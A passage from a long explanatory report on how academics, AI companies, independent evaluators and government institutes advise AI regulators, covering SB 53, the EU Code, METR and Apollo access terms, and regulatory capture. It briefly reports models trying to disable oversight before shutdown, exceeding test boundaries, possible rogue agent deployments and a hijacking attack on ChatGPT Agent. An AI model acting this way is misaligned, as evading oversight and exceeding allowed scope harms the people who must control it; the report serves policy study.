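| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | A yearly summary of the evidence | No |
| Legislative hearing | The committee holding it | Testimony and answers to questions | No |

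The last column understates these experts' influence, because officials can adopt advice they were free to ignore. California's legislature did so in 2025.

### From the California report to SB 53

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom sought advice from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) describes their task as a science-based analysis of where frontier models are heading and what risks they bring.

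*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists 23 authors, most of them at Stanford or Berkeley. Another 24 people reviewed a draft in March 2025, and the final version came out in June. The report contains eight principles and takes no position on any bill. It accepts theoretical prediction as evidence, noting that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive harm.

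The legislature repeated the opening sentence of the report's sixth principle in the findings at the start of SB 53, but left out one item. The first row of this table shows the change, and the second compares the report and the law on what developers should reveal about outside tests.

| | Report, June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key ways to increase transparency | "Whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" | "Whistleblower protections and public-facing information sharing" |
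| What to reveal about outside tests | How long and how deeply the evaluators could examine the model, whether the developer paid them, and whether it limited what they could disclose | "The extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" |

The law still mentions outside evaluators, but it doesn't require the details a reader would need to judge their work. A developer could truthfully report that two outside firms tested its model without adding that it paid them, gave them three days and could edit their findings. The working group also wanted legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith, which SB 53 doesn't provide. Legislators may have been cautious here because the bill Newsom vetoed had included compulsory outside audits.

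The working group's ideas on whistleblowers fared better. It had noticed that most existing protections cover reports of lawbreaking, but a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 protects staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so staff can now report a breach of one as a violation of the law. However, these protections apply only to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They exclude contractors, although the working group had raised the question of covering them.

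Similar wording doesn't prove that the report caused any of this. Senator Scott Wiener's bill already protected whistleblowers when he introduced it in February 2025, before the draft report appeared. He added the main transparency duties in July, a few weeks after the final report, so the working group probably influenced those more.

### Drafting rules and raising alarms in the EU

The 13 chairs and vice-chairs of the EU's Code of Practice have probably had the most direct influence on AI rules of any experts. The AI Office selected them to run four working groups, and they wrote successive drafts between late 2024 and July 2025. About a thousand participants commented, and the chairs held separate workshops with the companies that would have to follow the Code.

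Most, but not all, of the chairs were academics. According to his GovAI profile, vice-chair Markus Anderljung is director of policy and research at the non-profit institute and earlier worked on AI regulation in the UK Cabinet Office on secondment.

Drafting a code of practice gives an expert control over the wording, but unlike an academic author, a chair who thinks a certain test is essential has to consider whether companies will sign a text that requires it. Meta still refused to sign the final version of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

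The EU's scientific panel is less involved in drafting rules and more involved in enforcing them. The Commission can appoint up to 60 experts, who must be independent of all AI providers. They advise on how to evaluate general-purpose models and which ones pose systemic risk. They can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert must give reasons and describe the facts, and the Commission then decides whether to investigate.

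An expert who wants to raise an alert therefore needs evidence about a specific model. A theorist's general argument that systems trained in a certain way tend to deceive people probably wouldn't be enough, though it could help the panel decide where to look. Foundational research fits more naturally into the panel's advice on evaluation methods. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, which gives academics a way to get facts that developers would rarely give them directly.

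### Reviews of the evidence

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, is not binding. The British government chose Yoshua Bengio, a prominent machine-learning researcher in Montreal, to lead it. The first full edition involved 96 experts, including an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, and its main purpose was to summarise the evidence and identify where experts disagreed.

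It has been influential largely because other advisers rely on it. The California working group took its account of AI's capabilities and risks directly from that first edition, including the "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long. SB 53 was later meant to ease that dilemma.

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) also builds on Bengio's report. Eight senior researchers, all listed under universities or academic institutes, planned it, and more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft in Singapore that April. They included government officials and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The organisers left out policy research and looked for technical work that rivals would have reason to share, as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety.

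The 2026 edition addressed regulators' concerns more directly. It added a note that sorts the research priorities by policy area, such as child safety and cyber misuse, and a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. Its larger steering committee included the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an organisation that AI companies set up. Both editions recommend research, not rules that a regulator could adopt.

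The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without recommending policies. That autumn, Bommasani worried that President Trump's remarks at the UN had jeopardised the panel's role. The Assembly still appointed the members in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

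Legislative hearings are much quicker. A committee invites witnesses, who usually give a short statement and then answer questions. In July 2023 Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Politicians tend to invite witnesses they expect to agree with, so a hearing is a poor way to find out what most experts think. Hearings can still help lawmakers justify a bill. For example, SB 53's findings cite both hearing testimony and the California report.

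The same few people appear in many of these arrangements. Bengio led the international report, helped plan the Singapore Consensus, reviewed the California draft and chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California draft, a vice-chair for the EU Code and a contributor to the international report. The overlap has an innocent explanation, since few researchers know both the technology and the policy. But agreement among documents that share authors and sources is weaker evidence than agreement among groups that worked separately, and an official who reads all of them could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

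### Should NeurIPS lead a scientific consensus?

Bommasani thinks these arrangements lack a process for scientists to work out what they agree on, and he wants the NeurIPS conference to run one. Researchers produce a great deal of evidence (NeurIPS alone received over 25,000 submissions in 2025), and Bengio's report summarises it well, but Bommasani knew of no established process for finding agreement when he wrote.

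His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors for expertise and balance. The authors discuss the evidence repeatedly and don't vote. If they can't agree, they describe the disagreement using standard terms for probability, such as "likely", which means at least 66 per cent. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

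Bommasani proposes starting with a standing working group, a one-year track for papers that try to establish consensus, and debates at the conference with surveys before and after. He suggests two topics: which evaluations are good enough to count as the "state of the art" that the AI Act requires, and how to design the thresholds that determine which models a law covers.

Those are good choices, because regulators need answers to both questions and machine-learning researchers know something useful about them. NeurIPS can also reach many of these researchers, with over 16,000 people attending in person in 2024. But judging a test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen takes biologists as well as machine-learning researchers, and few biologists go to NeurIPS.

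A bigger problem is that the IPCC gets much of its authority from governments, which find it awkward to disown a summary they have approved. A statement from NeurIPS would lack that approval. Bommasani also acknowledges criticism that the IPCC's search for agreement can lead it to play down extreme outcomes. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so if they had to reach consensus, they could say least about the risks that frontier laws are meant to address.

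Some researchers will object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already helps form scientific consensus through peer review. This is only partly convincing, since reviewers accept a paper because they think it deserves an audience, which doesn't show that the field believes it.

His argument that nobody else is doing the job has also weakened. The UN panel drew inspiration from the IPCC, and he warns that parallel efforts can fragment a consensus. It would make more sense for NeurIPS to give the UN panel evidence of what researchers think than to compete with it.

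The surveys would be a cheap way to do that. If 600 attendees, chosen at random, all answered a yes-or-no question, the 95 per cent margin of error would be at most

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 600) ≈ 0.04

or about 4 percentage points. A link sent to everyone might attract more answers and still be less reliable, because people with strong views are more likely to reply. A random survey could also ask how researchers would divide a budget between foundational and applied work.

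### Relationships and summaries

*Troubling Translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) concludes from two case studies that reaching policymakers depends on building relationships and navigating settings where academics, officials and practitioners meet on unequal terms. It argues that the common advice to academics, to translate their findings into plain language, is incomplete. The paper focuses mainly on sociotechnical research, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions around it.

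One case is the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative. Data & Society's *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative* describes it as a peer-learning group of scholars, researchers and government leaders. The other is the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, through which NIST brought together more than 280 organisations to work on guidelines for measuring AI.

In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), lead author Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, describes the consortium's beginnings first-hand. At a NIST workshop in November 2023, she asked for civil society's concerns to be part of every working group, because bias and discrimination affect everything from evaluation to synthetic content. NIST didn't take up the request, and then turned the proposed working group on society and technology into one on safety and security.

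The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) records a similar request the following year from academics and civil society leaders, who said that frameworks for evaluating models should include sociotechnical perspectives. In June 2025, the Commerce Department changed the AI Safety Institute's name to CAISI and made it industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

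This history supports the claim that a clear summary isn't enough, since nobody at NIST seems to have misunderstood what Oduro wanted. Relationships may not be enough either. Oduro was involved at the start and had an organisation's backing, but she still didn't get the change. Access to officials may be necessary for influence, but officials also need a reason to act, and an election can replace the people a researcher spent years getting to know.

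Two cases can't show how often relationships work. Three of the paper's four authors are also at Data & Society, which runs the collaborative. Maintaining relationships takes time and money, and companies can afford full-time staff for it. If regulators listen mostly to people they know, academics may lose to lobbyists more often than they would if regulators relied on written evidence.

Clearer writing would still help. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by US state AI committees with academic research on AI's risks, and recommends clearer terminology and closer ties between policy and research. *Troubling Translation* also recommends existing government schemes that bring researchers into policymaking, though many academics may not know about them. The Stanford professor who speaks in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* held an appointment at the US AI Safety Institute for about a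 year.

### What the position gives and what it lacks

A professor doesn't have to ask her university's lawyers before telling a regulator that a company's safety test is worthless. She can publish the argument and will usually keep her job if a government or company dislikes it. The California authors wrote in their own names and stated that the report didn't represent their institutions' positions. Academics can also spend years on research that has no customer, which suits foundational work.

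University advisers often lack the facts they need. The California working group cited a 2024 index in which 14 major developers averaged 31 per cent for transparency about how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for transparency about their models' effects in use. The group was meant to advise the state on checking companies' claims, but for recent evidence of danger it relied heavily on what companies had chosen to publish, and it had to take some of their claims on trust. For example, it cited OpenAI's statement that o1 tried to disable its oversight in 5 per cent of tests in which it was led to expect a shutdown, and Google's statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks.

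Computing power is the other obvious shortage. The European Commission's example with Nvidia's H100 chips works out at about 1.76 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour. A university with 100 of these chips would reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk after

10²⁵ / (100 × 1.76 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 57,000 hours

which is about six and a half years of continuous use. California's threshold would take 65 years.

This rules out training a frontier model but not studying one. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so academics can freely examine the models' internals. On common benchmarks, these models are roughly 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. They are recent enough for studying most foundational questions, such as how a network represents deception, but a regulator can't use them to determine whether this month's closed model is safe to release.

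Academic advice is also slow. Newsom's experts took nine months to produce their June 2025 report, while UK AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement. The report repeated the view that models couldn't complete programming or research projects lasting several days on their own. A year later, METR's higher estimates of one model's time horizon cast doubt on that. The report's advice about disclosure has held up much better than its description of the technology, which suggests that slow committees should concentrate on rules that don't depend on what models can currently do.

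Ambitious researchers have little career incentive to advise regulators. Bommasani says that AI researchers give a synthesis of existing evidence less prestige than a new finding, whereas more mature fields have processes for deciding which evidence policymakers can rely on. The NeurIPS call for papers doesn't mention surveys or meta-analyses. A young academic who spends six months on a government report may have helped write a law and still have a weaker application for tenure. Advice therefore comes disproportionately from people who are already established or who are willing to accept the harm to their careers.

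### Industry money

University researchers can have a stake in the AI industry. They may depend on AI companies for grants, free computing or consulting work, and some own companies themselves. Fei-Fei Li, whom the California report lists under Stanford, also runs World Labs, an AI company she co-founded. Her role there doesn't show that the report was biased, and the report recommended disclosure requirements that companies might have preferred to avoid.

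Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends extensively on industry funding, that many attendees work in industry, and that its leadership has industry ties. He thinks the organisers could manage the risk this creates much as they handle conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. The comparison doesn't quite work, because most papers don't affect most reviewers, so a reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to someone else. A consensus on compute thresholds would affect nearly every large AI company that sponsors the conference, and there might not be enough people without conflicts to take over.

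How much an expert's funding matters depends on what officials ask her. Other researchers can check a proof, or an experiment on a model that anyone can download, whoever paid for it. Funding is a greater worry when officials ask which risks deserve attention or how much risk is acceptable, because others can't check those judgements in the same way. It may also influence which questions researchers never study. The count by Strauss and colleagues is somewhat reassuring on this point, because universities published far more than companies on misinformation, though both neglected areas such as medicine and finance.

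Disclosure rules cover only some of these ties. Witnesses from outside government who testify to the US House of Representatives must declare related federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but they don't have to declare research grants from companies. Members of the EU's scientific panel must be independent of AI providers, a stricter rule that could exclude some of the people who know the models best.

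Depending on a company for access can create a conflict of interest even without payment. A researcher who needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one. The California working group cited earlier research finding that companies discourage safety work by "implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers" who expose flaws. Public funding wouldn't remove that threat, but legal protection for good-faith testing would reduce it, as would access that a regulator grants and the company can't withdraw.

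## Advising regulators from a company or an independent evaluator

Academic advisers mostly have to rely on what AI companies choose to publish. Researchers at those companies know far more because they use models before the public does, see how their colleagues train them, and hear about failures that never reach the news. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research get some of this information, on terms they negotiate with each company.

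METR's work in early 2026 shows some of what other outsiders miss. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models, and told it how their staff used these models and how the companies monitored them. They also reported some incidents privately. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR learned enough about the models' architecture, or internal design, to establish that none of them could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. Outsiders who can only talk to the models would find this very hard to establish, and it matters because people can only monitor reasoning they can read.

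METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. Regulators rarely get a finding that puts an upper limit on a danger, and this one depended on information only the companies had.

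### How company knowledge reaches government

Governments usually learn such things when a company decides to publish them. Companies do this most routinely through the system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards released with the model. OpenAI wrote one for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company cites that card as part of its work on monitorability, or keeping a model's reasoning open to inspection.

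Companies also report incidents. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described how two outside testing partners had found its models exceeding the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests. It blamed the test setup and the models' growing abilities, and pointed out that testers sometimes lower a model's safeguards on purpose. The point is fair, but it comes from the company that made the models, and a regulator reading the report has little to check it against.

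Consultation responses let companies say what they think the law should be. Anthropic (2023) told a US agency that developers should register details of their models with the government before training, and that testing by outside experts, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, should be mandatory before release. SB 53, which California passed two years later, requires neither. So a company's advice can be stricter than the law that follows it, although Anthropic also wanted audits light enough to protect American competitiveness. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) offered standards writers the company's lessons on outside testing.

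Company and government staff share some knowledge directly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving CAISI, the US government's testing centre, early access to a product. Officials can also read work that companies publish jointly. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and released the results.

The most influential documents have probably been the companies' safety frameworks, because California's SB 53 made publishing one a legal duty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what these frameworks share, including conditions for halting a model's release or development. The law copied the format but doesn't require companies to promise either halt. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it thought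 its models were unsafe. A researcher who drafts a framework is therefore writing something close to law, but her employer can still change it.

### Whose view an official is hearing

Someone who works at OpenAI might give an official the company's position, the findings of a published paper, or a private opinion, and these can differ a lot.

The clearest recent example of employees speaking for themselves is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026. It called on the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The letter asked for the means to slow down if necessary, a much smaller request than an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and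 Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives.

They wrote to the government because their employers can't easily act alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down by itself loses ground to the others. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees who objected to looser limits on military AI addressed their own companies instead. Management could grant that request without a new law.

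OpenAI's statement on the July letter was milder than what some of its staff were saying. In the statement, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the company said the world might "at some point in the future" need to pace AI, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Mikita Balesni, one of its safety researchers, wrote that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. His colleague Jasmine Wang called speeding towards self-improving AI extremely dangerous.

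Wang counted 1,386 signatories in the end and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at the leading companies, which implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. The letter shows that well over a thousand people with inside knowledge were worried enough to sign it. But it was not a poll, and the employees who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree, since many people avoid signing things that might annoy their employer.

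Published research is easier to check than an opinion because other people can examine the methods. The company may still influence what is published and how it is presented. For example, the introduction to OpenAI's report on its joint tests with Anthropic mentions that OpenAI had since launched GPT-5, with "substantial improvements" in several of the areas tested. Officials can disregard such promotion and still use the test results.

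### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Wang, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Tomek Korbak. The company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages. Korbak says the company told him he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels".

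Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that he says talking to METR was his job. The three fired researchers believe they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's interests, and say they never got a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what they have described, and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns.

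Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Both accounts may be true, if OpenAI enforced a real secrecy rule against people whose safety work involved talking to outsiders. Either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that, before his dismissal, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

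The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53, in force since January, probably don't cover contact with an independent evaluator. They cover employees who take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The three might at least have had the kind of safety job the law covers.

Their concerns might still have been too general to qualify. One was that new model designs might make future systems harder to understand or control. That warning is important for a regulator to hear early, but it isn't obviously a "specific and substantial danger". Even an employee who does qualify may have to persuade a court that the company's stated reason for firing her wasn't the real one.

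### Who pays the evaluators

An independent evaluator could in principle give the public information that AI companies' employees can't share. How well this works depends partly on who pays the evaluator.

METR is funded by donations, and its *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its fundraising page, *METR*, rules out donations from employees of frontier AI companies or made at their direction. However, METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that those companies give it access to models and free tokens for its tests. A company therefore can't cut METR's salaries, but it can stop METR from working on that company's models.

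Other arrangements are less independent. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that anyone embedded in an AI company shouldn't have other significant business with it. Goodfire, an interpretability company that is assessing OpenAI, reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion. Refusing such an offer is a good sign, but few auditors receive one from the firm they audit.

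The terms of publication matter as much as the funding. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR at first had only informal arrangements with companies, which also gave it computing credits. By June 2026 it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, with access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards. But OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top, so readers can't know what it would have said without that review. METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the four participating companies had allowed it more editorial independence than in earlier work.

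Even a well-funded evaluator with good access can run out of time. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site at OpenAI, over three visits. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator admitted that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. This account comes from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), which is sharply critical of OpenAI and whose publisher's parent organisation has sued the company.

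Access also affects whether laws work. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, evaluators and governments might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. It said this could undermine the aims of rules including the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. The two companies then made very different arrangements.

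| Arrangement | What the evaluator can examine | What it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and staff knowledge, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
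| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and test results, and approved employees | Two reports, with redactions for confidentiality but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of a model from its largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Tests of alignment, and selected models | Nothing about models that are only used internally |
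| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Some lessons, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The first row comes closest to the promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic laptops and office space. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, and METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. This was a real concession, since both companies had earlier sought significant control over publication. If an evaluator can say that a company removed something important, a regulator has a reason to ask for it.

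OpenAI's assessments are shorter and narrower. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and Transluce has six weeks. A critic quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

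Apollo's terms allow it to publish information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This is a sensible precaution against publishing rumours, but it also lets OpenAI keep an awkward fact out of the report by refusing to confirm it when one employee is the only source. Apollo may then say that OpenAI refused and explain how this limits its conclusions.

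thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four assessments but notices that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. For California this is the biggest gap, because SB 53 makes breaking those commitments illegal. An evaluator could finish its work, find nothing wrong, and leave the state no better informed about whether the company was obeying the law.

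The exclusion of architecture at Anthropic is awkward because METR's risk assessment relied on an architectural fact, that the companies' best models had to write out long reasoning. If a company adopted a design that could reason at length without writing it out, monitoring would get much harder, and an evaluator would want to know at once. Without disclosing the full design, the company could state whether its models still have to write out long reasoning. It could then let the evaluator test the claim experimentally, much as METR did by measuring how models performed without written reasoning.

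Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison is flattering, because a bank examiner works for the regulator, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, and a company that dislikes its evaluators can choose different ones next time. METR can still inform the government in public. Its president gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face attack on 30 September, but he had no power to make OpenAI change anything.

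### How advice can turn into capture

Political scientists call it regulatory capture when advice from regulated firms shapes rules to suit the firms instead of the public. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes three forms of capture.

- Material capture works through money and careers, such as campaign donations or the prospect of a job in the industry.
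- Cultural capture works through sympathy. Officials may see people in the industry as members of their own group, defer to them because of their status, or become loyal to them through long acquaintance.
- Information capture can mean burying officials in complex material, or showing them only part of the evidence.

The last form is hard to detect because nobody has to lie. Suppose a company runs 20 tests on a model, finds serious problems in 4, and sends the regulator 8 of the clean results. Each report is accurate. If the company had picked 8 of the 20 at random, the chance that all of them would be clean is

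C(16, 8) / C(20, 8) = 12,870 / 125,970 ≈ 0.10

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. So the clean set would turn up by luck about one time in ten, and every time if the company selects it. The regulator can't tell the difference by reading the reports more carefully. It would do much better to ask for a list of all the tests and choose which ones to see.

The brief's main AI example is the expert group that wrote ethics guidelines for the European Commission. Only 4 of its 52 members were ethicists, and one participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". The group removed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens, and industry representatives considered the resulting vision more positive.

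This looks like capture, but the number of ethicists doesn't prove it, because a technical expert doesn't necessarily side with industry. The effect was partly temporary, since the AI Act later banned several uses of AI. Evidence from other channels is mixed. For example, businesses did not include large numbers of citations in their public comments to US agencies.

Capture can affect evaluators as well as officials. METR's ban on donations from company employees guards against material capture, but not against the sympathy that may develop when people share an office for months. Evaluators who depend on company documents are also open to information capture. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw some evidence that was not available to the public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that it did not review whether Anthropic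 was right to leave that evidence out. Disclosing such gaps doesn't remove the problem, but it lets officials know what METR hasn't checked.

### Would rules fail without the companies?

The companies' best reply is that rules written without their expertise won't work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes political institutions as very slow and points out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A rule can be out of date before it takes effect if the people drafting it don't know what is coming. For example, OpenAI's playbook says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, and a law that fixed those tests in place would have missed much of what AI agents do now.

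The brief accepts much of this, since it says that only people close to frontier development may be able to anticipate some new risks. But the companies may not know everything a regulator needs. In July 2025, CAISI's experts examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and found two security flaws that were new to OpenAI. They at first thought the product's other defences made the flaws harmless, but then found a way to combine the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent. The attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

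This is one case, and OpenAI chose to publicise it, but it shows that government experts with early access and the right skills can find problems the developer has missed. The developer fixed the product and the government learned how such attacks work, without either having to let the other decide what counted as safe.

Knowing a product well also doesn't make a company a good judge of whether to sell it. Boeing's engineers knew more about the 737 MAX than anyone at the US aviation regulator. According to the brief, the aircraft's disasters were partly due to an arrangement Boeing had lobbied for, which let it certify its own work. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is a milder example. The people who made that decision understood the technology very well, but they were also competing with other companies.

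On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked US Senate leaders to have the government, rather than companies, set binding safety standards for advanced AI. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and a federal law that would let states go further. They thought additional measures, including whistleblower protections, deserved attention, but did not include them in their minimum requirements.

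The letter says the companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules", but nothing in it would stop officials from asking company researchers how a test works or whether a proposed threshold makes sense. Their expertise is a good reason to ask them, but not to let their employers decide how much risk the public should accept. The argument from expertise is also weaker when a company keeps the relevant facts secret. If a rule turns out badly because officials didn't know about an unreleased model or an unreported incident, the company that withheld the information is partly to blame.

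## Working on AI safety inside government

A government that doesn't want to rely on companies, or on evaluators whom companies can dismiss, can employ its own researchers. The UK, the United States and the EU have all done so since 2023, but they gave these researchers different jobs. UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, test models and advise officials, but neither can make rules or punish anyone for breaking them. The EU's AI Office can also test models, but its main job is to supervise the companies that the AI Act covers.

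| | UK AISI | CAISI (now CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | A decision by ministers, with no statute | A decision by the executive, without an act of Congress | A decision by the Commission, with powers from the AI Act |
| Money | About £66 million a year | About $10 million a year | A share of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | 20 to 25 people in mid-2024, with departures since | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy officials |
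| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand it |
| Publication | Publishes findings on named models | Had stopped by August 2026 | Must protect companies' confidential information |
| Enforcement | None | None | Can restrict a model and fine its developer |

The staff figures aren't comparable, because many people at the AI Office work on promoting AI or on other parts of the Act, and only one of its units specialises in safety. The EU therefore probably has fewer people who could run tests than Britain, which spends the most on testing. But Britain can't act on the results, as the EU can.

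Enforcement powers also mean that a test may have to serve as evidence in court. A company can ignore a flaw that UK AISI reports. But if the AI Office fines a company because of a test, the company can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, so the testers need records that will hold up against the company's lawyers.

A columnist in Mint wants Britain to give UK AISI "more teeth", arguing that there is little point in monitoring a dangerous technology that nobody can stop. Enforcement powers would make its access more secure, but might also make companies less open, because they would be disclosing problems to a body that could fine them. Aviation has the same difficulty, and US pilots report their mistakes to NASA rather than to the regulator that can suspend their licences. A government could likewise separate its AI testers from its enforcers, as long as the enforcers can get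 the facts some other way.

### Why Geoffrey Irving left company research

Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined UK AISI in April 2024. He is now its chief scientist. He gives two main reasons for the move in *Why I joined AISI*.

His first reason was that he thought safety research, both theoretical and experimental, was too slow compared with progress in AI. He expects that many approaches would work given enough time, but all of them still have important conceptual or experimental problems to solve before anyone can rely on them. He thinks most people at AI companies mean well, but the market pushes them to put speed first. Governments can tell the public what the uncertainties are and help companies coordinate on safer decisions. He moved towards policy partly because he thought the technical work needed more time than companies would give it on their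 own.

His second reason was that he could make more of a difference there. Safety research was short of people in general, but the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought UK AISI was the better choice. He also found company work uncomfortable because it can speed up AI as well as make models safer, though he thinks the arguments for doing it anyway are often right.

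Irving's article is a recruitment piece, so it emphasizes the advantages. Its claim about scarcity applies to 2024, when UK AISI was less than a year old, and the institute has since hired many more technical people. Irving himself says it would be bad if every safety researcher moved close to policy.

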